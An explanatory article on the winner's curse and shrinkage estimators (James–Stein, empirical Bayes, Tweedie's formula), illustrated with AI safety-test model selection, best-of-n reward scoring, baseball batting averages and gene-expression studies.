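# Shrinkage estimators for the true safety of the models and outputs that score best

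## Why the best score overstates the quality behind it

Shrinkage estimators correct a noisy measurement by moving it toward a central value, usually the average of similar measurements. The noisier the measurement, the further it moves. Statisticians have used them on data ranging from batting averages to genome scans. They matter most when someone measures many things, keeps the one that measured best, and wants to know how good it really is.

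People who build and buy AI systems often choose whatever scores best. A company runs several language models through a safety test and deploys the one with the fewest failures. A chatbot drafts twenty answers to one question and returns the one that an automatic grader rates highest. In both cases the winning score is too good on average, even if the scoring is fair to every candidate. The winner's curse is the expected amount by which the selected candidate's score exceeds its true value or, for failure rates, where lower is better, falls short of it.

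### Scores, true values and errors

A candidate's true value is the quality, or the failure rate, that unlimited testing of the intended kind would show. A failure rate is the share of test cases in which a model behaves unsafely. Nobody can test without limit, so the tester sees only a score:

score = true value + error

Part of the error is sampling error, which comes from testing on a limited number of items. A model that fails on 2% of all prompts of some kind will fail on 10 out of 500 on average, but it may fail on 7 or 14 in a particular set of 500. Sampling error shrinks as the tester adds items. The other part is measurement bias, which remains however many items there are, because the test measures something other than the true value. It is simplest to start by assuming that each score is unbiased, meaning that a candidate's errors would average to zero over many repetitions of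 the test.

The candidates can also be single outputs. Developers train a reward model to predict how highly people, or a checker of correct answers, would rate an output. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for preferable responses. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to one prompt independently, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Here the reward is the score, and the quality it is supposed to predict is the true value.

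### How unbiased scores produce a biased winner

Suppose two candidates are equally good, and each one's score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, independently of the other. In three of the four equally likely cases, at least one score is too high, so the winner's score is one point too high. In the fourth, both scores are one point too low, so the winner's is too. The winner's score is therefore half a point too high on average, although each candidate's own error averages zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) uses a similar example, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints. If the two errors always went in the same direction, the winner's score would be too high as often as too low, and its error would average zero.

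The general proof is short. Call the candidate with the highest score W and the candidate with the highest true value B (they may be the same one). W's score is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most as high as B's. So

score of W − true value of W ≥ score of B − true value of B.

The right-hand side is B's error, which averages zero because the test results don't affect which candidate is B. The left-hand side must therefore average zero or more. Unlike B, W is selected partly because of its error. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent, or the scores to be equally noisy.

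Scores below first place are distorted too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, a study of language model leaderboards, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out that among models of equal ability, scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. Keeping the test items secret doesn't fix this, because the cause is sampling noise, which private tests also have. Ordinary error bars don't help either. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that standard measures of uncertainty are no longer valid once the analyst has picked the candidate because of its score.

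### How large the overstatement is

Suppose n candidates have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The winner's curse is then σ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That expected maximum has no simple general formula, but numerical integration gives it to any precision. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values:

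| Number of candidates | Expected largest error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

The figure grows slowly as candidates are added. Going from 10 to 100 adds about one standard deviation, so ten candidates already produce about 60% of the overstatement that a hundred would. Even ten billion candidates would bring the figure only to 6.45. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the square root of 2 ln n as an upper limit in its analysis of best-of-n sampling. This limit is rather loose for small groups (3.03 at n = 100, against a true 2.51).

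Suppose ten models in a safety test all have a true failure rate of 2%, and each answers its own random set of 500 prompts. The standard deviation of one observed rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.63 percentage points. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest observed rate should be about 0.96 points below the true rate. The model that looks safest will therefore show a failure rate of about 1.0% on average, half its real rate, even though all ten are equally safe.

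The normal approximation puts the lowest rate slightly too low here, because failure counts this small have a shorter tail on the low side. The exact binomial calculation gives 1.1% on average. The gap widens with a hundred models, where the approximation gives 0.4% and the exact calculation 0.6%. If a model with a 2% failure rate is named in advance, the chance that it fails five times or fewer in 500 is 6.5%. For the best of ten such models, the chance is 49%.

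Bigger tests help, but halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks, as Xu and colleagues work out for leaderboards, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. With 2,000 prompts per model, the lowest of the ten failure rates would average about 1.5%. The error is larger relative to the true rate when failures are rare, as they are in safety tests of good models. If all ten models had a true failure rate of 20% instead of 2%, the best of them on 500 prompts would show about 17%, which is a seventh too low. At 2%, the best model's measured rate is half its true rate.

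The best score overstates true quality most when the candidates are equally good. When their true values lie far apart, the truly best candidate usually wins without needing a lucky error. Smith and Winkler simulated three candidates with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of one. Their 2006 paper reported wrong figures, which Ben-Haim's notes still include. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones. With no spacing, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average. The overstatement falls to 0.54 at a spacing of one standard deviation, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three, while the chance of picking the truly best candidate rises from 33% to 73%, 92% and 98%. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a spacing of one standard deviation, so moderate differences between candidates offer less protection than it suggested.

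For larger groups it is convenient to let the true values themselves follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ. The scores then have variance σ² + τ², and reliability is the share of this that belongs to the true values, τ²/(σ² + τ²). It runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where they are exact. The best score stands about M√(σ² + τ²) above the group average, where M is the figure from the table, and on average a share of one minus the reliability of that lead is error. The winner's curse comes to

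M × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With no spread in true quality, the expected overstatement is Mσ, as before. With reliability at one half, it is still 71% of Mσ. A test can therefore be good enough to separate strong candidates from weak ones and still considerably overstate the quality of the top scorer.

### The winner's own value and the best available value

"Too high" needs a point of comparison, and there are two. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of experiments that compare several treatments, separate them. The selective winner's curse compares the winner's score with the winner's own true value; this is the winner's curse in the ordinary sense. The global winner's curse compares the same score with the true value of the truly best candidate. The gap between those two true values is the regret, which is what the chooser loses by having picked the wrong candidate.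 An identity ties them together:

selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

Suppose model A has a true failure rate of 2.0% and model B one of 2.4%, but the test happens to show 2.2% for A and 1.6% for B, so the developer picks B. B's measured failure rate is 0.8 percentage points below its own true rate (selective) and 0.4 points below the true rate of A, the better model (global). Users experience a failure rate 0.4 points higher than they would have with A (regret).

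Someone about to deploy B wants to know how often B will fail, and needs a correction aimed at B's own value. Someone asking how safe the safest available model is needs a correction aimed at that model's value, and that model may not be B. Berman and colleagues find that methods that do well on one of these targets can do badly on the other. Regret depends only on which candidate wins, so lowering B's score after the choice makes the developer's forecast more accurate but doesn't change regret or the model users get. In the example of ten identical models, regret is zero and the two curses are equal.

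### Other names for the same effect

Researchers in several fields discovered this effect independently. The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. If builders bid for a contract and each misjudges the cost somewhat, the lowest bidder has probably guessed too low and may lose money on the job. Smith and Winkler coined "optimizer's curse" for decision analysis, where a firm estimates the value of several projects, picks the highest and is disappointed on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the decision can be sound even though the estimate of its outcome is too high. If the scores are equally noisy and there is no other information, picking the top one is still sensible.

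The winner's curse is a consequence of a broader pattern, regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains this pattern with exams. A student with an extremely high midterm mark will on average get a less extreme mark in the final, without having become any less able, because luck on the day contributed to the first mark. Very low marks likewise tend to be followed by higher ones, and both effects occur whether or not anyone selects the students for anything. The winner's curse is the error of someone who takes the top mark at face value and so tends to overestimate the student's ability.

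AI safety researchers usually call this effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds, roughly, that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimize for the measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. The regressional variant has the simplest model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy then also selects for high noise, so the goal will predictably be lower than the proxy. They call this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric. Their "noise" covers every difference between proxy and goal, including sampling error and differences that no amount of testing would average out.

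### Errors that more testing does not remove

Measurement bias that is the same for every model, such as a test that is too easy for all of them by the same amount, raises every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. But if the bias differs between models, say because some developers trained on prompts that resemble the test, selecting the top scorer favors models whose scores are inflated by bias, just as it favors models whose scores are inflated by luck.

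In the example of ten models with a 2% failure rate, such biases might vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If each model were tested on 50,000 prompts, sampling error alone would make the winner look only 0.1 points better than it is. With the biases included, it would look almost 0.5 points better, and increasing the test to a million prompts would change that very little.

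Testing the winner again on fresh items, the standard remedy for bad luck, fails here too because the second test repeats the bias. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give an example from another field. They simulated data on the placement of refugees in cities, in which no placement rule could beat random assignment. A common method, which predicts each person's chance of employment with a statistical model and evaluates the chosen rule with those predictions, still estimated gains of around 60%. They note that most earlier work on the winner's curse assumed unbiased estimates, in which case using separate data for choosing and evaluating would solve the problem. Their theoretical examples show that splitting the data does not fix this method, since a second model can share the first one's bias.

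Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it should cover. When reliability is estimated from repeated tests, biases that differ between models but stay the same from one test to the next are counted as real differences in quality, so the estimate is too high. A reward model that is a fixed function is an extreme case, because it gives the same output the same score every time, and rescoring can never expose its mistakes.

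### What a correction has to know

A principled way to correct a score for sampling error is to use the posterior mean, which is the candidate's expected true value given its score and the prior. The prior is the distribution of true values in the group the candidate comes from. If a developer knew that all ten models in the example fail 2% of the time, the prior would be a single point, and the posterior mean for the model that scored 1.0% would be 2%. If the failure rates of models of this kind were known to range from 0.1% to 10%, the same score would deserve much more trust.

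Smith and Winkler showed that someone who chooses by posterior means, and believes them, should expect no disappointment on average, provided the prior and the assumed error distribution are right. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get those distributions from somewhere. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior, which is the distribution of true values, from the whole group's scores and then uses it to compute each posterior mean. Berman and colleagues expect this to work best when the true values plausibly come from one common distribution and there are enough candidates to estimate its spread. With only a handful, the estimated spread is noisy, and a candidate that is far better than the rest can be marked down too much.

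## Shrinking every score toward the group average

The simplest prior to work with is a normal distribution. If the errors are also normal, the correction moves every score toward the group average by the same fraction of its distance from that average.

### The posterior mean as a weighted average

Suppose the true values in a group have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each score adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a candidate's true value t, given its score x, is proportional to the density of t in the group times the density of x for a candidate with that true value:

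exp(−(t − μ)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(x − t)² / 2σ²).

The two exponents add up to a quadratic in t, so the result is another normal distribution, and its mean lies where the product peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (t − μ)/τ² = (x − t)/σ². Solving for t gives

posterior mean = r·x + (1 − r)·μ, with r = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The estimate weights the candidate's own score by its reliability, r, and the group mean by 1 − r. The variance of the true value around this estimate is rσ², which is always less than the raw score's σ².

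Suppose a group of models has an average true accuracy of 70% on some kind of question, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A test of about 130 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. Reliability is then 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, so the estimate for a model that scores 80% includes only 36% of its 10-point lead over the average. Its expected true accuracy is 73.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

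The formula doesn't include the number of candidates. A score of 80% becomes 73.6% whether it was the best of five or the best of a hundred, because once the analyst knows μ and τ, the other candidates' scores add no information about this one. The correction still accounts for the winner's curse growing with the size of the field. The top score tends to be higher in a larger field, so shrinking its distance from the group average by the same fraction takes off more points, and on average the reduction exactly equals the winner's curse.

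### Estimating the spread of true values

In practice the analyst has to estimate μ and τ from the scores. The average score serves for μ. For τ, the analyst starts from the variance of the scores, which is τ² + σ² on average. The error variance σ² usually follows from the number of test items, so the analyst can subtract it:

estimated τ² = observed variance of the scores − σ².

If the scores of the models above had a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated variance of true safety would be 25 − 16 = 9, which gives the standard deviation of 3 points. When the candidates have different standard errors, the analyst subtracts the average squared standard error. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, makes this the middle step of empirical Bayes, after measuring each unit with a standard error and before computing the posterior means.

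The subtraction can give a negative number when the scores happen to lie close together. Analysts then usually set τ to zero and give every candidate the group average.

Putting even a good estimate of τ² straight into the formula leads to slightly too much shrinkage. Morris (1983) explains in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* that this happens because the share to remove, σ²/(σ² + τ²), is a convex function of τ². An underestimate of τ² therefore raises this share by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. A small correction factor offsets the excess shrinkage.

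### The James–Stein theorem

The James–Stein estimator has that factor built in. For n candidates with average score x̄, let S be the sum of the squared distances of the scores from x̄. The version that shrinks toward the group average is

estimate = x̄ + (1 − (n − 3)σ²/S) × (x − x̄).

Since S is about (n − 1)(σ² + τ²), the fraction (n − 3)σ²/S estimates how much of the variance in the scores is noise. If the fraction exceeds one, the analyst sets the bracket to zero, which improves the estimator further.

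Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that shrinking raw scores in this way can improve on them, and he and Willard James published the explicit formula in 1961. Their theorem needs no prior and treats the true values as fixed numbers. Whatever those values are, the shrunken estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores if the errors are normal with equal variance and there are at least four candidates. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, note that the target can be any constant vector, so the guarantee holds even if the target is badly chosen. Three candidates are enough when the target is fixed in advance.

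The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof for a fixed target of zero, and the same steps work for the group average. The squared error of any estimate can be split into its squared distance from the score, minus the squared error of the score, plus twice the product of the two errors. For normal errors, the expected value of that product equals σ² times the average rate at which the estimate changes when its own score changes. A shrunken estimate changes less than one for one, and this lowers the total. Working it out for the James–Stein formula gives

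expected total squared error = nσ² − (n − 3)²σ⁴ × (expected value of 1/S).

The first term is the total error of the raw scores, and the second is always positive. How much shrinkage reduces the error depends on the spread of the true values. If the true values are far apart, S is large and the estimates hardly differ from the scores. If they are all equal, the total error is 3σ² for any n, so for ten equally good models shrinkage would remove 70% of the total squared error.

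Statisticians found this paradoxical because the candidates may be unrelated. Part of the explanation is that scores are, on average, more spread out than the true values behind them, whatever those values are. Moving the scores slightly closer together therefore reduces the expected total error across all candidates.

Shrinkage can reduce the total error without improving every estimate. The textbook chapter simulates ten candidates, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. Each is measured with an error of standard deviation one, and the scores are shrunk toward zero. Averaged over a thousand runs, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and lowered the error for each of the nine ordinary candidates, but it raised the squared error for the outlier from 1.08 to 2.04.

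The theorem counts every candidate's error equally, and Morris points out that the guarantee fails if one candidate's error counts even twice as much as the average. A developer who deploys the top model and discards the rest gives all the weight to that model's error, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The case for shrinking the winner's score therefore rests on the prior. If the true values are like independent draws from one normal distribution, shrinkage lowers the expected error for each candidate. Walters stresses that total error falls even when the normal model is wrong, but this doesn't guarantee a smaller error for the top candidate.

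### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known demonstration uses batting averages, the share of a player's official turns at bat ("at-bats") that produce a hit. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The later averages cover about 370 at-bats per player, so they can stand in for the true values.

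In *Interview with Carl Morris*, Morris told Albert that a real test of Stein's estimator needed at least one batter who was very different from the rest, and he and Efron picked Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh. Clemente had batted 45 times by the weekend when the figures came out. The estimator requires equal variances, so they searched microfilms of *The New York Times* for other players with exactly 45 at-bats.

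The variances were still unequal because the sampling variance of a batting average y depends on the player's true average. Efron and Morris therefore transformed each batting average to √45 × arcsin(2y − 1), which has a variance close to one whatever the true average is. Clemente's .400 becomes −1.35, and the lowest average, .156, becomes −5.10.

On this scale S is about 18.95. It would average 17 if all 18 players were equally skilled, so their results differed only slightly more than luck alone would produce. The formula removes 15/18.95, or 79%, of each player's distance from the group average and keeps 21%. Simple subtraction, without the James–Stein correction factor, would have kept only about 10%. The table below shows the results converted back to batting averages, with a "limited" column for a variant explained later.

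| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein | Limited | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .308 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .222 |
| Berry | .311 | .273 | .273 | .273 |
| Spencer | .311 | .273 | .273 | .270 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .268 | .268 | .263 |
| L. Alvarado | .267 | .264 | .264 | .210 |
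| Santo | .244 | .259 | .259 | .269 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .259 | .230 |
| Unser | .222 | .254 | .254 | .264 |
| Williams | .222 | .254 | .254 | .256 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .254 | .303 |
| Petrocelli | .222 | .254 | .254 | .264 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .254 | .226 |
| Campaneris | .200 | .249 | .242 | .285 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |

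The total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates, a ratio of 3.5. The advantage doesn't depend on the transformation, since *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) gives totals of 0.077 and 0.022 on the ordinary scale. Shrinkage made the prediction more accurate for 15 of the 18 players, all except Swoboda, Rodriguez and Clemente.

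### The leader who really was exceptional

Clemente's early average was too high, as expected for the leader, but less inflated than the formula implied. He batted .346 over the rest of the season. The raw average was .054 too high and the James–Stein estimate .056 too low, so shrinkage replaced one error with another of about the same size. Efron and Morris weren't surprised, because Clemente's record in other years showed he was an exceptionally good hitter. They had chosen him for that reason, but the formula treated him as one more draw from the same group as the other 17 players.

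Their remedy was a "limited translation" estimator, which follows James–Stein but moves no estimate more than a set distance from its score. James–Stein had moved Clemente by 1.56 standard deviations. The table's version has a limit of 0.68, which puts him at .351, very close to what he went on to hit. With 18 candidates, James–Stein's expected squared error for a single candidate can be as high as 4.60 times that of the raw score. The limit lowers this maximum to 1.52 times and keeps 80% of James–Stein's overall reduction in error. The textbook chapter uses a looser limit of one standard deviation, which puts Clemente at .334 and loses only about 10% of the reduction.

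The limit also reduces the correction for players who were merely lucky or unlucky. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then batted .316, and the limited estimate for him (.218) is worse than the unlimited one (.244). The effect is clearest for the four leaders, who averaged .367 at first and .286 afterwards. James–Stein predicted .284 for the four, which was almost exactly right for the group, though it was wrong about Clemente. The limited version predicted .319, which leaves about 40% of the original overstatement.

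From the 45 at-bats alone, an analyst could not have distinguished Clemente from Jay Johnstone, who started at .333 and then hit .222. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand whether it is worse to shrink a truly exceptional leader's score too much or a lucky leader's score too little. If the main concern is the winner's curse, the limit on shrinkage is a poor default.

An interval around the estimate is a better way to allow for exceptions. Morris calculated intervals that account for uncertainty about the spread of abilities. His 95% intervals were 37% shorter than the conventional ones and contained the later averages of all 18 players, while the conventional intervals missed one. An average of .400 was at the 98th percentile for Clemente, so it was unlikely but possible.

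### Scores that are not equally noisy

Few real comparisons give every candidate the same number of test items. The posterior mean accounts for this by giving each candidate its own reliability, τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²), where σᵢ is the standard error of that candidate's score. Candidates with short tests move further toward the average than those with long ones.

Shrinkage can change which candidate ranks first when some scores are noisier than others. A candidate can lead only because it had the shortest test, and shrinkage pulls noisier scores further toward the average. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the estimates but keeps their order. Efron and Morris show the effect of unequal noise with the rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The top city had a rate 29% above what its age mix predicted, with a standard error of 30 points, and the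 second was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage cut the second city's figure only to 19%, but it cut the top city's to 3.5%, which moved that city to twelfth place.

Estimating τ is harder here because the best weights for the candidates depend on τ. Morris starts from a guess, computes the weights, re-estimates τ and repeats, usually for four to eight rounds. He also advises against using the James–Stein formula itself in this setting. When variances differ, versions that keep its guarantee for total squared error have to shrink the precise scores more than the noisy ones, which he calls absurd.

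### Shrinking toward a prediction

The group average is a crude target when the analyst knows something else about the candidates. The analyst can instead regress the scores on that information and shrink each score toward its predicted value. The prior then describes the spread of true values around their predictions, which is usually smaller than their spread around the group average. For a player like Clemente, a prediction based on earlier seasons would have been a far better target than the average of 18 hitters.

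The US Census Bureau needed income figures for thousands of places with fewer than 500 people, where its sample was too small to be accurate. As Morris recounts, Fay and Herriot (1979) applied shrinkage by combining each place's sample figure with a regression prediction based on housing values and tax data.

Morris's example is Ty Cobb, who batted over .400 in three of his 24 seasons. Morris asked whether Cobb was ever a "true" .400 hitter or just a slightly weaker hitter with good luck. He fitted a quadratic curve to Cobb's career and shrank each season's average toward it, typically by 62% of the distance. This lowered Cobb's best season, 1911, from .420 to .392. The estimated chance that his true average that year was at least .400 was 34%, which no other season exceeded.

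Yet the chance that he was a true .400 hitter in at least one of the 24 seasons was about 88%, if the seasons' probabilities are independent. Albert, using a newer method that also treats the curve as uncertain, gets 76%. Both figures are consistent with the 34% for 1911, because the 34% concerns the season that scored best, while the other two concern the best true season, whichever it was. The selective and global winner's curse differ in the same way, and a list of posterior means gives a direct estimate only for the season that scored best.

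### A larger test, with mixed results

Shrinkage can also give poor estimates when the group is badly chosen. Morris warns that adding a pitcher's batting average to the 18 players would probably worsen everyone's estimates, since pitchers are not picked for their hitting. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) tested several methods on a group with this problem.

Brown used batting averages from the first three months of the 2005 season to predict those for the remaining three, for every major league player with at least 11 at-bats in each half. Brown fit the methods on 567 players and checked them on 499. At-bats varied widely among players. Pitchers averaged .153 in the first half and everyone else .255. The table gives each method's total squared error as a share of the error from using each player's own first-half average, after Brown subtracted the error due to luck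 in the second-half results. The two normal-prior methods differ only in how they estimate the prior.

| Prediction | All players | Nonpitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own first-half average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group average for everyone | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| James–Stein | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Normal prior, method of moments | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Normal prior, maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

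The raw averages were the worst predictors in all three groups. Giving every player the same number was more accurate even in the mixed group, and much more accurate in the two separate groups. Brown estimates that a nonpitcher would need about a season and a half of at-bats before his own average became the better predictor.

But shrinkage wasn't always better than ignoring the individual scores. For all players together, the maximum likelihood version, which is close to the method Efron and Morris had used for the El Salvador cities, had a slightly higher error than the plain group average (0.90 against 0.85). Brown attributes this to better hitters having more at-bats. Maximum likelihood gives the most weight to players with many at-bats, whose averages lie close together, so it underestimated the spread of abilities and pulled nearly everyone to the same value. James–Stein, which shrinks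 all players by the same fraction, did much better here, although Morris had advised against it for unequal variances. The lowest error, 0.51, came from a method that doesn't assume a normal prior.

Splitting the players into pitchers and nonpitchers removed most of the trouble, but James–Stein was then only slightly better than the group average among nonpitchers, and worse among pitchers. Once the groups were fairly uniform, half a season of batting was little help in telling which players were better. In Brown's simulations, the better methods differed so little that their order could easily change from one season to the next, and the only certain result was that the raw averages were worse.

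## Reading the correction from the shape of the score distribution

Linear shrinkage follows from a normal prior, which fits some groups badly. Brown's pitchers and hitters formed two clusters, and the most accurate method for both together did not assume a normal prior. In other groups, most members are ordinary and a few are exceptional, so the right discount varies with the score. If the errors are normal, an analyst can read that discount from the distribution of the scores without working out the prior.

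### Tweedie's formula

Let g(t) be the density of true values in the group, which can have any shape, and f(x) the density of scores. A score of x can come from any true value t with an error of x − t, so f adds up all the possibilities:

f(x) = ∫ g(t) φ(x − t) dt,

where φ is the normal density of the errors, with standard deviation σ. Differentiating φ(x − t) with respect to x multiplies it by (t − x)/σ², so

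f′(x) = ∫ g(t) φ(x − t) × (t − x)/σ² dt.

By Bayes' rule, g(t) φ(x − t)/f(x) is the density of the true value given the score. Dividing both sides by f(x) therefore turns the right-hand side into the average of (t − x)/σ² over that distribution, which is (posterior mean − x)/σ². The left-hand side becomes f′(x)/f(x), the slope of the logarithm of f. Rearranging gives

posterior mean = x + σ² × (slope of log f at x).

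The formula contains the density of scores but not the prior. Herbert Robbins published it in 1956 and credited it to the statistician Maurice Tweedie, though Hayashi (2025) notes that Koenker and Gu trace it to a 1926 paper by Dyson.

With a normal prior, the scores are normal with mean μ and variance σ² + τ², and the slope of their log density is −(x − μ)/(σ² + τ²). Putting that slope into the formula gives r·x + (1 − r)·μ, which is the linear shrinkage of the previous section.

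A small example shows why the slope matters. Suppose a model scores 80% on the earlier test, which has a standard error of 4 points, and its true accuracy is either 76%, with 4 points of good luck, or 84%, with 4 points of bad luck. Errors of +4 and −4 points are equally likely. If models with each true accuracy are equally common, the expected true accuracy is 80% and the score needs no correction. If the weaker models are four times as common, good luck is four times as likely as bad luck to explain the score, and the expected true accuracy is 77.6%.

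A steep drop in the density of scores near the top is a sign that weaker candidates greatly outnumber stronger ones. If the density around 80% halves every 4 points, its log slope is −0.17 per point and the formula subtracts 2.8 points. If it halves every 2 points, the formula subtracts 5.5 points.

The discount also depends on the shape of the upper tail. In a normal distribution, the log density falls more and more steeply, so higher scores lose more points. If the density falls exponentially, the slope of the log density is constant and all high scores lose the same amount. If the density falls more slowly, the highest scores lose the least. Between two clusters, the density can rise with the score, in which case the formula moves the score up. These results assume normal errors and don't hold if the errors have heavy tails, as a reward model's may.

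### From a histogram to a corrected score

Bradley Efron turned the formula into a practical correction for the winner's curse in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). The procedure needs many scores with the same error variance. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, applies it to a study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. The researchers were looking for genes whose activity differed between the two groups. The steps are:

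1. Compute a z-value for each gene, which is roughly the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. The errors then have a standard deviation of about one.
2. Divide the range of z-values into narrow bins of equal width and count the genes in each bin.
3. Fit a smooth curve with a few parameters to the logarithm of the counts. Efron used Poisson regression, which gives little weight to bins that hold few genes, and a spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly.
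4. Find the slope of the curve at each gene's z-value and add it to the z-value.

The table shows the five genes with the largest z-values in either direction. Its last column gives the linear shrinkage estimates for comparison. The z-values have a standard deviation of about 1.13, which implies a reliability of only 0.22.

| Gene | z-value | Tweedie estimate | Linear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
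| 610 | 5.29 | 4.11 | 1.16 |
| 1720 | 4.83 | 3.65 | 1.06 |
| 332 | 4.47 | 3.24 | 0.98 |
| 364 | −4.42 | −3.57 | −0.97 |
| 914 | 4.40 | 3.16 | 0.97 |

The two methods' estimates for the leading gene differ by a factor of more than three. Most genes have nothing to do with the disease, so their true values are zero or close to it. A normal prior that fits this majority has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which makes a true value of 4 practically impossible. Tweedie's formula allows for a few large effects among thousands of null ones. It shrinks z-values between −2 and 2 close to zero but preserves most of the size of the extreme ones.

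A higher score can therefore lose fewer points than a lower one. The lecture notes *One-Parameter Exponential Families* fit a slightly different curve to the same data. In that fit, a z-value of 3 drops by 1.69 to 1.31, while gene 610 drops by 1.35, from 5.29 to 3.94. The notes estimate that 37% of genes with a z-value of 3 have no real difference, but the chance that even one of 6,033 null genes would score as high as 5.29 is about 1 in 2,700.

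Efron checked the correction against known true values in a simulation that García Rasines describes in *Selective Inference*. He drew 1,000 true values from an exponential distribution with a mean of one, added normal errors with a standard deviation of one, and repeated this a hundred times. The 20 highest scores in each run were about one unit too high on average, which is what the formula predicts for an exponential tail with a log slope of −1. After the correction, their errors centered on zero. Geneticists now use the same steps on genome scans, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes them as a way of sharing information between genetic variants.

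The correction is proportional to σ², so an error in σ² changes the correction by the same factor. Efron's 2010 article includes a study of 7,128 genes in 72 patients with two types of leukemia. In theory, the z-values of the null genes should have a standard deviation of 1, but the center of the histogram had a standard deviation of 1.68. Using the theoretical value would have led to the conclusion that about 35% of the genes differed between the two types. Efron suspects that unmeasured differences between the patients, such as age or sex, added variance to every gene's score. The Tweedie correction is 2.8 times as large with σ = 1.68 as with σ = 1. The researchers could notice the problem only because they had good reason to think that most true values were zero.

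### Modeling the scores or modeling the prior

An analyst can fit a curve to the prior g instead of to the scores. The analyst models the logarithm of g as a flexible curve with a few parameters, works out the density of scores that each choice of parameters would produce, and picks the parameters that make the observed scores most likely. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for each candidate.

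Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, compares the two approaches on simulated data with errors of standard deviation one. One group has 1,500 true values in two separate clusters, and the other has 3,200 in a single, slightly skewed cluster. The table gives the average squared error. Its last row shows the lowest error possible for someone who knows the exact distribution of the true values but not which value belongs to which candidate.

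| Method | Two clusters | One cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Curve fitted to the scores | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| Curve fitted to the prior | 0.571 | 0.493 |
| Distribution of true values known | 0.563 | 0.489 |

Both methods come close to the ideal. Modeling the prior roughly halves the remaining excess error, and its results vary less from run to run.

Modeling the prior works better partly because it can produce only score distributions that could really occur. The true posterior mean always rises with the score, because its slope equals the posterior variance divided by σ². A curve fitted freely to a histogram can instead give a higher scorer a lower estimate. Modeling the prior also gives the whole posterior distribution, so the analyst can calculate, say, the chance that a candidate's true value lies above some required level.

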